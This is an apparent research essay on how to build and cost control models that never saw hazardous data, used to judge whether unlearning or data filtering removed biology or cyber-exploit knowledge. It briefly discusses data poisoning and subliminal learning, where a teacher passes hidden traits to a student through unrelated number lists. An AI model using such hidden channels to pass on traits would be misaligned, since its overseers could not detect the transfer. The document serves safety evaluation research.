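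The threshold may matter as much as the classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, the two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the documents from the final phase of training when the classifier's threshold was about 0.01, but only 2.02% when it was 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues chose the lower threshold after little tuning. They released a model filtered at 0.5 but left it out of their main tests, so we can't tell from those tests how much knowledge the extra documents kept at 0.5 would have added.

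### Precision and recall on a million documents

Recall is the share of target documents that a filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are targets. A filter that removes everything has perfect recall but very low precision.

Suppose we run the *Deep Ignorance* word list on one million web documents. At the rate O'Brien and colleagues found in pretraining, it would flag 8.42% of them, or 84,200. In a sample of pages that the list had flagged, Llama classified 8,538, about 11%, as containing target material. If that sample is typical, about 9,600 of the 84,200 flagged documents contain target material and 74,600 do not.

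O'Brien and colleagues report much higher precision, 58% on scientific documents and 44% once they added the flagged web pages. But more than a third of their test documents were target documents, compared with perhaps one in a hundred on the web. When target documents are rare, even a small false-alarm rate means that a filter flags more harmless documents than target ones.

The number of target documents that slip through depends on recall:

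| Recall | Target documents in the million | Caught | Missed | Missed in all 410 million pretraining documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9,800 | 9,600 | 200 | about 80,000 |
| 80% | 12,000 | 9,600 | 2,400 | about 1 million |
| 50% | 19,200 | 9,600 | 9,600 | about 4 million |

O'Brien and colleagues measured the filter's recall at 98%, but this is probably an overestimate. Most of the target documents in their test were papers from the same collection that had supplied the word list, or rewritten versions of those papers. The rest were web pages that the list had already flagged, so it could not miss them. The test therefore didn't measure how often the list misses a web page that discusses the subject in other words.

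Labelling a random sample of unflagged documents would give a better estimate. With 98% recall, about one unflagged document in 4,600 is on target, so a sample of 5,000 should contain about one. With 80% recall, about one in 380 is on target, so the sample should contain about 13. This would take far fewer labels than the 75,000 the project already collected, but an expert would have to check each hit. Even a labeller with a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% would produce about 25 false hits.

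Low precision matters for a control too. The filtered model's training data is also missing the 74,600 harmless documents, so their absence may cause some or all of the difference between the filtered and exposed models.

### A control fitted to its benchmark

O'Brien and colleagues extracted their word list from the biology papers released with WMDP, which include the ones its makers used to write the questions. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in target papers rather than general biology papers. The filter is therefore especially good at removing the vocabulary of the papers used to write the questions.

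The same collection of papers also supplied the classifier's target examples, the abstracts for the open-book test and the text for the fine-tuning attack. Nearly all the evidence that the filtered models lack knowledge of hazardous biology therefore concerns the subjects those papers cover. If an evaluator uses these models as controls for a new test, written by experts who have never seen the papers, the models may have enough knowledge to answer some of the questions, which would set the false-positive floor too high.

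Chen and colleagues have a similar problem. They compared their classifiers on artificial documents. Claude made the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and the harmless ones by answering science questions from MMLU. They then judged the filtered models largely on WMDP and MMLU. A classifier can score well on the artificial documents by telling WMDP answers from MMLU answers, which is easier than recognising dangerous text on the web.

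A researcher could measure how much this matters by building the filter without one of the six subjects in WMDP's biology questions, such as viral vectors, and then testing the model on that subject. If the model scores as poorly on viral vectors as on the other five subjects, the filter generalises beyond its examples. The researcher would first have to sort the papers by subject, because WMDP does not list which paper each question came from.

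### Withholding words instead of documents

When a long harmless document contains a few dangerous sentences, filtering by document means either losing the harmless text or keeping the dangerous sentences. In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

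They tried two ways of withholding a token. With masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never reads them. Masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn the harmless words around the medical ones. But the model may still learn something about the medical words by reading them as context.

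This makes removal the better method for a never-exposed control. Rathi and Radford also found a difference when they fine-tuned their largest models on medical text. To predict that text as well as an unfiltered model, the model trained with removal needed about four times as much of it as the one trained with masking.

Nobody had labels for individual tokens, so the researchers made them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They had Claude models describe about 16,000 features of the language model Gemma 2 9B and pick out the medical ones. They discarded features whose descriptions fitted badly, which left 600 medical features.

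They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features above a threshold of four standard deviations over the mean. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600 features at all, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Running Gemma over the whole training corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on these labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, because "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term.

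Rathi and Radford compared filtering by token with filtering by document. They used each filter to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data, trained 521-million-parameter models on what remained, and measured how badly each model predicted medical and biology articles. When the two filters worsened prediction of medical articles equally, the token filter worsened prediction of biology articles less. On their own tests, the document classifier had a higher F1 score than the token classifier (0.94 compared with 0.89), but the two had different tasks and labels, so those scores don't establish which makes the better filter.

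Rathi and Radford's largest models scored near chance on two medical exams. In free answers they often used medical words without understanding them, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". However, simple probes on the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, though they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models can recognise words they were not trained on. An evaluator whose probe only detects whether a text is medical could therefore credit a model with medical knowledge it doesn't have.

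### How much bad labels matter

Rathi and Radford also flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and trained models on data filtered with the altered labels. The first few errors did the most harm, so even a nearly perfect classifier may not be good enough. Their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens.

A lower threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with much of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But the models also got worse at everything, so a control made this way would need an exposed twin that had lost the same amount of harmless text.

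Coarse labels were less of a problem. When the researchers gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, token classifiers trained on those labels filtered only slightly worse. The researchers also trained classifiers on labels from a much weaker model. The token classifier became more accurate than the weak model, while the document classifier became less accurate.

Randomly flipped labels damage a control less than systematic errors do, because they let through only a little text from each medical subject. Real classifiers make systematic errors, such as missing slang or one branch of the field. A filter could correctly label 95% of the target text and still leave almost all the text on one subject in the training data. The resulting model would score poorly on medical questions on average but would be a bad control for that subject.

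### Skills that come from other text

Rathi and Radford concede that their classifier detects text about medicine, while an ideal filter would remove the text that makes a model capable of medicine. Some medical text teaches little, and a model may also gain the capability from text that never mentions medicine. They argue that their results support filtering by subject in the case of medicine. However, most of their tests measured medical knowledge, and text about medicine is the obvious source of that knowledge.

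Yoon and colleagues describe a case where the substitution fails. A company uses a competitor's model without permission to generate worked solutions to mathematics problems, then trains its own model on them. The company's model gets better at mathematics in general. The company then has to delete the solutions. If its model refuses to answer those problems, the deletion will appear to have worked when tested on them, even though the model is still better at every other kind of problem.

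They call such an ability a derived capability, meaning one that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond its examples. They test the model on new problems and compare it with one retrained without the solutions.

In this case the company at least knows which files to remove, whereas a developer worried about a capability has to work out which files contribute to it. A filter for dangerous chemistry will keep worked solutions in algebra, for example, and if those improve a model's reasoning about chemistry, the control will have much of the skill it was supposed to lack.

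### Tracing an answer back to its data

Data attribution tries to find the relevant text by its effect on the model instead of by its subject. A common tool is the influence function, which estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if one training document were given slightly more weight in training. Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, both suggest filtering by influence as future work.

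In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare facts with skills. They searched 2.5 billion tokens of training data from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, for the documents that most influenced the models' answers. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, and the answer often appeared in the most influential ones. For simple mathematics problems, the answer usually didn't appear in the most influential documents, and the same documents tended to help with many problems of one type, often by demonstrating the method in formulae or code.

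If this holds for dangerous subjects, a filter can remove a fact by removing the documents that state it, but to remove a method it must find every document that demonstrates the method, whatever the document's subject. The evidence does not yet establish this. The reasoning tasks were simple, and an influence function approximates the effect of a small change to one document's weight. Removing 10,000 influential documents together might weaken the capability more than the estimates suggest, or hardly at all if the next 10,000 teach the same method. Finding out would require retraining the model without those documents.

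### Ordinary code and computer attacks

Cyber-offence is probably the hardest case for a topic filter, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, divides the work into stages. A security analysis explains a flaw. A proof of concept triggers the flaw, for example by crashing PHP, without giving an attacker anything useful. An exploit uses the flaw for an attack, such as running code on somebody else's machine.

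A developer who wanted to keep the analyses and withhold only the exploits could not rely on labels from public code repositories. *CyberDualEval* notes that these repositories use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently. Even a perfect filter for exploits would leave in the ordinary code and debugging discussions that teach a model how programs fail.

Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that the choice of data to withhold matters. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits a step-change over earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a step up in its cyber abilities in separate tests. Yet Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which attributes the skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous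 behaviour.

Leaving out security exercises does not prevent a model from becoming good at attacks, and it is unclear whether leaving out security text would. Pretraining data can include published exploits even if the model never trains on a security task, and Mythos Preview's skill may depend on both that text and general training in code.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, as ITPro reported. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, although the new model was more capable overall. This could mean that the efforts worked a little, or that the new model's improvements happened to be in other areas. To tell which, an outsider would need a version trained without those efforts.

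According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said it had avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, directly on offensive cyber tasks and called the gains a by-product of broader improvement. Anthropic found the model better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but substantially behind the more powerful Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that in one set of tests, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 found them 80% of the time. Opus 5 turned flaws into working exploits in 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

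Finding flaws may come from general skill with code, while building exploits may need training of its own. If so, withholding data would be more promising. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, and exploits may just be the harder task, on which a somewhat weaker model falls behind first. Mythos Preview is also evidence against the idea that exploits need their own training, since it built them well without security training.

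Claude Fable 5 is not a useful control either, because its cyber capability is suppressed rather than absent. Despite its headline, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that guardrails block the model's cyber answers and send those requests to Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic released the same model with fewer safeguards as a version of Mythos.

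### How to find out whether a capability has a source

To find out whether anyone can identify the data behind a capability, researchers can withhold candidate data and retrain. For exploits, they could train one model on everything and three others with equal amounts of text removed. The first of the three would lack documents that a classifier labels as security writing, the second would lack the documents with the highest estimated influence on exploit tests, and the third would lack a random selection of code. Each version would need several training runs, and a separate team should write the tests so that the filtering isn't fitted to them.

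Suppose the full model builds exploits for 40% of the test programs and solves 60% of ordinary programming problems. Removing random code from the training data barely changes either score. If removing security writing instead lowers the exploit score to 12% and leaves the programming score at 59%, the exploit capability comes largely from an identifiable topic, and a topic filter can produce a control for it.

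If removing security writing only lowers the exploit score to 36%, but removing the influential documents lowers it to 15% and leaves the programming score at 58%, then exploit skill has a separate source that the topic label didn't cover. Somebody would have to read those documents and describe them well enough for another developer to find their equivalents in a different corpus. If the exploit score falls only when the programming score falls with it, there is no separate source to withhold. A model that couldn't build exploits would then program too poorly to serve as a control for a model that programs well.

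Such an experiment needs models that can build exploits when no data is withheld. Rathi and Radford found their smaller models too weak at medical exams to show whether filtering had made a difference, and building exploits for real software is much harder. Small models could exploit toy programs with planted flaws, but that ability might come from different data than the ability to exploit real software.

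## Why exact controls are costly and imperfect at frontier scale

A developer who wants to know which data gave a model the ability to exploit real software has to retrain a model large enough to have that ability, leaving out the data in question. At the frontier, this means paying a second time for one of the largest training runs in the world. The second model would also differ from the first in ways unrelated to the withheld data.

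### What one twin costs

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic in pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The largest estimate that the research institute Epoch AI had published by September 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. That is about 22,000 times as many, and newer models may have taken more.

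Such a run would cost roughly $700 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour. This assumes that training achieves 40% of the chip's maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so that 5 × 10²⁶ operations take about 350 million chip-hours. On the same assumptions, one of O'Brien's models costs about $32,000. A developer that owns its chips will pay a different price, but the gap between the two costs will still be very large.

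One control is rarely enough, because developers worry about several hazards and two training runs on the same data produce different models. The table assumes four hazards (biology, chemistry, nuclear and cyber) and a cluster of 200,000 chips used only for this work.

| Plan | Runs | Cost | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control for one hazard | 1 | $0.7 billion | 10 weeks |
| One control for each hazard | 4 | $2.8 billion | 9 to 10 months |
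| Five controls for each hazard | 20 | $14 billion | 4 years |
| 59 controls for each hazard | 236 | $165 billion | 47 years |

The last row shows what it would take to rule out a false-alarm rate above 5% for each hazard, if no control raised a false alarm. Even the four-year plan would be too slow to be useful, because the model under test would be obsolete long before the controls were ready.

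Withholding all four subjects from the same five models would cut the bill to $3.5 billion. But those models would be a poor match for one that had unlearned only virology, because they would also lack some chemistry. An evaluator could not tell how much of their low virology score came from the missing chemistry.

Filtering the data costs a frontier developer very little. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 H100s to filter all their data, or 2,880 chip-hours. That was about 18% of the roughly 16,000 chip-hours that training one of their models would take at the assumed speed. But the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it. At the same rate, filtering 20 trillion tokens would cost about $210,000, or 0.03% of $700 million. So a frontier developer can afford to filter its data but will hesitate to pay for the second model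 that would show whether filtering worked.

Outsiders usually can't train the control model, whatever their budget, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, retraining requires the whole training set. Their 2024 survey lists several studies in which researchers tried to make a language model respond much as a retrained one would, and notes that the researchers couldn't check whether they had succeeded because retraining was impractical.

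### Filling the gap that the filter leaves

Even if a developer pays for a filtered twin, filtering leaves a gap in its training data. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, which would be about 42 billion tokens in a run of 500 billion if those documents were of average length. The real gap was probably larger, because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms.

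Leaving the gap would probably make the twin a slightly weaker model overall, so O'Brien and colleagues filled it by repeating documents. By the same estimate, their filtered models trained twice on about one in 11 of the kept documents, and may have memorised those documents better than the unfiltered model did. Adding new documents avoids the repetition, but the twin can then learn things that the exposed model could not.

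Any of these effects may be small, but they matter when the evaluator wants to attribute a difference of two or three points on a hazard test to the missing data. The evaluator could measure them by training an exposed model with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed, but this would cost another $700 million.

Removing documents also changes the order of the remaining data. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so removing one document early in the run shifts everything after it into different pieces and batches. Developers could prevent this by replacing each removed document with a harmless one of exactly the same length. The two runs would still diverge, because each change to the weights affects all the later ones, so the comparison would still mix the effect of the data with chance.

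### Repeating the post-training

O'Brien and colleagues only needed answers to single questions, so they did not train their models to follow instructions, which avoided what may be the largest mismatch. A commercial model goes through a long further stage called post-training. This often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely.

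The model therefore produces much of its own training data. Two models that differ at the start will make different attempts and learn from different text, even if the developer gives them the same tasks and scoring. A filtered twin that lacks virology knowledge may also fail at tasks in neighbouring subjects, receive no reward there, and end up worse at them than its pretraining alone would explain.

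Human feedback raises a similar problem. Raters typically compare two answers from the model and pick the better one. If the developer reuses the ratings of the exposed model's answers, the twin trains on text written by a model that saw the withheld material. If the developer collects new ratings, different people will judge different answers months later, and the twin will differ from the exposed model in style as well as knowledge.

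Post-training has also become a large project in itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's newest model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with "substantially larger post-training compute" and joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. A twin that skipped this stage would not be a control for the model people use.

### Knowledge that arrives through other models

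A filter checks documents, but part of a modern model's training comes from other models. If those models were trained on the withheld material, they can pass some of it on.

The simplest way for withheld knowledge to reach the twin is through synthetic text. If an exposed model writes a million textbook pages for the twin to train on, a few of them may describe the withheld technique. The developer can filter these pages too, but the filter will miss some, as it does with web pages. Having the filtered model write the pages would keep the technique out, but the twin's synthetic pages would then differ from the exposed model's on every subject, not just the withheld one.

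Surviving correct facts may explain why the false biology papers in *Deep Ignorance* often raised the filtered models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which O'Brien and colleagues had not filtered, wrote those papers by altering real ones. For one version, it was told to make changes that a non-expert would not notice, which could easily leave correct facts in place. Checking the papers for such facts would help show whether the models learned from those facts or, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, only became better at guessing.

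Developers also train models on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the allegation is true, filtering Moonshot's own web data could not guarantee that any given fact was absent from K3, because Moonshot did not control what Fable had learned.

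Distillation need not transfer all of the teacher model's knowledge. The Decoder treats K3's weak results on cyber exploits as support for the allegation. Those results may be weak because Fable's guardrails block cyber requests, so a model trained on its answers would learn programming much better than hacking. O'Brien and colleagues also describe a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (2025), who suppressed a capability by distilling a model on filtered data. Lee and colleagues used student models with at most 500 million parameters and tested no more than 500 steps of further training.

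A model can learn about a withheld subject from rewards even when a filter removes all text about it. Suppose that, during reinforcement learning, a filtered model answers 1,000 four-option questions on the subject eight times each, and a judge model with knowledge of the subject rewards the right answers. A model that only guesses will find the right answer at least once for about 90% of the questions, since 1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90. Training then reinforces those guesses, so the model can learn about 900 answers from yes-or-no signals. This works only where a guess has a reasonable chance of being right. A model is very unlikely to guess a 30-step protocol in one attempt, though a judge that gave credit for each correct step could teach it gradually. Automatic checks that reward working exploits can teach a model in the same way, so a cyber filter has to cover the training tasks as well as the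 documents.

### Owls in lists of numbers

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student through text that seems unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every output that was not purely numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining lists. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

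A filter for text about owls could not have prevented this, because the training data contained no such text. But the effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and a result that Cloud and colleagues proved helps explain why. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. There is no such guarantee when the starting weights differ.

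The owl experiment tested a trait, so it is weak evidence about facts. The student already knew what owls were, and the numbers only shifted a preference. A filtered model lacks the many precise details that make up a laboratory protocol, and nothing in the experiment suggests that lists of numbers would supply them.

Another experiment in the same paper transferred something closer to an ability. A small network trained only on images of random noise learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy (chance is 10%). It was trained to match some extra outputs of a teacher network, and these outputs did not stand for any digit. This worked only when both networks had started from the same random weights, and the student needed the teacher's exact numerical outputs. Text generated by a language model contains much less information about the model's weights than such outputs do.

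A simple precaution for a pretrained control is to start it from different random weights than any model that writes its training data. However, starting the control and the exposed model from the same weights would help them match as closely as possible. It is unclear how much sharing a start matters here, because the proof covers only small steps from a shared starting point, and a fully pretrained model has moved very far from its random start. A control made by fine-tuning is at greater risk because it and its teacher may share an entire pretraining.

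### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found several developers mentioning pretraining filters in 2025, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these developers gave precise details of what it had removed, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. There is a safety reason not to specify what was removed, since an attacker could use a list of the removed documents to find dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues did not release their own filtered pretraining data, out of caution. The safety reason does not apply to the amount removed or to the test results.

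Moonshot went further when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Maier's newsletter commentary *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company had found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced this to security-related text in mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public version, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

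The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek:

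| Model | Exploit tasks solved | Number of tasks, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. If each task counts as either solved or not, any test of up to 200 tasks that gives these four scores must have a multiple of 21 tasks. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks without the security data. That difference could easily be luck, because two equally good models, each with an 86% chance of solving any given task, would differ by two or more tasks about half the time. With 84 tasks, the gap would be eight, which is harder to explain by chance, though a second training run might still give a different gap.

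The uncut version gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3 and the released version gained 47.7, so 83% of the improvement remained after the cuts. At face value, the filter was weak. Ordinary programming tasks may have taught most of the skill, or a good deal of security material may have passed through the filter. The exploit scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Checking whether the cuts made the model slightly worse at programming in general would require ordinary coding scores for both versions.

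The released model is not a never-exposed model either. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the two versions in the comparison presumably share K3's pretraining, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Moonshot measured the effect of leaving security data out of the later stages of training. This is much cheaper than pretraining a twin, which is probably why the comparison exists. But it doesn't show how a model would score if its pretraining had also left out writing about security.

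Of the four items that O'Brien and colleagues looked for, Moonshot reported what kind of data it removed and how it judged the result. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data or the amount of computing, so it is unknown how much data Moonshot removed. He calls the comparison rare and suggests asking other developers for the same comparison.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* notes that nobody had independently verified the results. Moonshot has since put the weights of the released model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so outsiders can now measure the model's hacking skill. To check the effect of the cuts, they would also need the version trained without them, but publishing it would give everyone the extra hacking skill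 that Moonshot wanted to keep out of open models. An outside body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could test both versions privately and publish only the scores.

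## Cheaper substitutes for a full retraining

A proxy control replaces a retrained model when retraining is too expensive. No proxy matches a retrained model exactly, so an evaluator needs to know whether the proxy scores higher or lower than a retrained model would. A score that is too low sets the false-positive floor too low, which causes false alarms. If the score is too high, the floor is also too high, and the evaluator may miss that a model kept part of the knowledge.

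### Smaller twins

The simplest way to save money is to train a smaller model. Developers usually increase training text in proportion to model size, so a control with a tenth of the parameters also trains on a tenth of the text and takes about a hundredth of the compute. If the full-size control cost $700 million, the smaller one would cost about $7 million. An evaluator can use the savings to train a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of several sizes and see how the results change.

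Rathi and Radford did this for medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect of filtering as an equivalent reduction in training compute. They plotted how badly unfiltered models of each size predicted medical articles (their loss) against the compute used to train them, with both axes logarithmic, and joined the points with straight lines. Then they found the point on this curve that matched a filtered model's loss and read off the compute.

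slowdown = (compute used for the filtered model) / (compute at which an unfiltered model has the same medical loss)

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for the filter that removed tokens and about 30-fold for the filter that removed documents. So the largest token-filtered model predicted medical articles about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Matching the unfiltered model of the same size would take more than 7,000 times as much filtered training, because the filtered models improved more slowly with compute.

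The figure of 7,000 also seems to rest on an extrapolation. If the models trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a 7,000th of the largest run's compute would train a model of about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters and took about eight times that compute, so the matching point probably lies outside the measured curve. The figure of 30 for document filtering is better supported, because a 30th of the compute would train a model of about 330 million parameters, which falls between two models that Rathi and Radford trained.

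A fairly modest difference in loss can also produce such a large ratio. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, cutting compute by a factor of 7,000 raises loss by 56%, and cutting it by a factor of 30 raises loss by 19%. Loss may also overstate how little a token-filtered model knows, because training never rewarded the model for producing medical words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem for masking, which is one reason they also gave their largest models medical exams.

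A small twin is likely to understate both the effect of filtering, which grew with model size, and how well relearning distinguishes suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. Rathi and Radford applied the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP to their unfiltered models, then trained all the models on medical text. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered one, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. Both gaps widened with model size.

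Filtered models get better at some tests as they grow, which is a problem for an evaluator who needs a floor. Rathi and Radford trained probes to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The probes did worse on small token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, but the difference shrank as the models grew. A floor measured on a 61-million-parameter filtered twin would therefore be too low for a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

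Measuring the floor at several sizes helps an evaluator estimate it for a larger model. Suppose it is 52% for the smallest twin, 54% for one ten times larger and 56% for one a hundred times larger. If the trend continues, the floor for a model a hundred times larger than the largest twin is 60%. An evaluator who used 56% as the floor for that model would mistake four points of ordinary improvement for surviving knowledge.

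But Rathi and Radford warn of a U-shaped curve, in which filtering works better as models grow up to some size and then works worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. Rathi and Radford call for scaling studies beyond seven billion parameters.

The evidence is mixed on how much the leftover samples matter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite work on data poisoning by Souly and colleagues in which the number of bad samples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Training sets grow with models, so a filter that misses a fixed share of the target text lets through more samples as models grow, and may eventually let through enough to influence the model. But Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*,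 found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. A model is much less likely to memorise a password that appears once if the corpus is large. If so, missing a fixed share should do no more harm in a larger corpus.

One result concerns a deliberately planted behaviour, and the other concerns the recall of particular texts. Neither measured the ability to reconstruct a subject from scattered hints, which a frontier model might have. If that ability appears only in models larger than the largest twin, the extrapolated floor will be too low, and the evaluator will report leftover knowledge in a model that inferred the answers.

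### Branching from a checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints of a model during training. If one was saved before the model first trained on the forget set F, a developer can restart from it, leave F out, and repeat only the rest of the run. The result is equivalent to a model retrained from scratch without F, apart from the usual variation between runs.

How much this saves depends on where F appears in the data. Developers normally shuffle their documents, and the first of n randomly placed documents appears, on average, 1/(n + 1) of the way through. The developer therefore saves an average of half the run if F is a single document, a tenth if it is nine documents, and almost nothing if it is a few thousand papers on virology.

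A developer who planned ahead could put all the sensitive text at the end of pretraining, so that the branch would be short and the developer could train several copies of it. But Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early if the model will be deployed. They trained six models of one billion parameters, inserting texts at different phases of pretraining, and found that a model can forget sensitive text once it stops training on it. Putting the text early therefore reduces the risk that the finished model repeats it, but leaves no clean checkpoint to branch from.

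Forgetting also makes a late branch misleading. If a developer restarts from a checkpoint that has already processed some of F and trains it on the retain set for a long time, the model may stop showing any knowledge of F even though traces remain in its weights. It might be an adequate control for ordinary questions, but under fine-tuning or probing those traces could raise its score, and therefore the floor.

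Filtering only the last phase of training has the same weakness. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when filtering started. Starting 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective, as measured by the slowdown. In *Deep Ignorance*, the final phase begins 91% of the way through. That phase includes many scientific papers, so it may matter more than its length suggests, but if filtering started only then, the model would already have processed most of the training data unfiltered.

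None of the released *Deep Ignorance* models tests this directly. All five filtered models were trained on filtered data in both phases, so comparing them shows only the effect of the choice of filter. The release also includes a checkpoint of the unfiltered model from just before the final phase. Anyone could continue training it on 50 billion filtered tokens, a tenth as many as it had already processed. If training one of these models costs $32,000, the extra training would cost about $3,000. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered pretraining data, so anyone trying this would probably have to filter a similar mixture themselves.

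The comparison would be worth the money. If the new model scored near the fully filtered models on hazardous biology, final-phase filtering would be a useful proxy for full filtering at about a tenth of the price. If it scored near the unfiltered model, this proxy would set the floor far too high.

Branching can also start from the filtered model. Rathi and Radford note that most of the gains from filtering come early, and suggest that a developer could train a filtered model and then add the withheld material back for trusted users. The same procedure would give a filtered control an exposed twin without a second full run. But the twin would have learned the subject late and all at once, so its knowledge might be easier or harder to detect than knowledge picked up throughout pretraining.

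### Planted knowledge

Researchers can avoid searching for a clean checkpoint by inventing the knowledge to be tested. TOFU's fictitious authors are the standard example, and the controls take only a short fine-tuning run. But Wei and colleagues point out that models memorise differently in fine-tuning than in pretraining, so they planted text in the pretraining data of their Hubble models.

The main release contains eight models, one for each combination of size (one or eight billion parameters), amount of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens), and kind of data (standard or perturbed). The standard models trained on English web text. The perturbed models trained on the same text with extra passages inserted, including biographies, book excerpts, court cases, conversations and benchmark questions. The researchers randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with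 fewer possible counts for the smaller collections. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

They also kept the two members of each pair unusually similar. They first searched the web text for passages that matched the planted ones and removed 7,540 documents. They then inserted each planted passage between two documents and trimmed the surrounding piece of training text back to its original length. Everything else stayed in nearly the same order, which avoids the shift that removing documents normally causes.

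An evaluator gets two controls from this design. The standard model has never seen the planted passages, and the perturbed model has never seen the passages that the lottery assigned zero copies. Invented scores for a probe on the biographies show why it helps to have both:

| | Standard model | Perturbed model |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies inserted 16 times | 54% | 70% |
| Biographies inserted 0 times | 55% | 56% |

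The perturbed model scored 16 points higher than the other model on the inserted biographies. It also scored a point higher on biographies it had never seen, presumably from exposure to the format, so about 15 of the 16 points come from exposure to the particular biographies. The inserted biographies were chosen at random, so the two sets should not differ systematically in difficulty.

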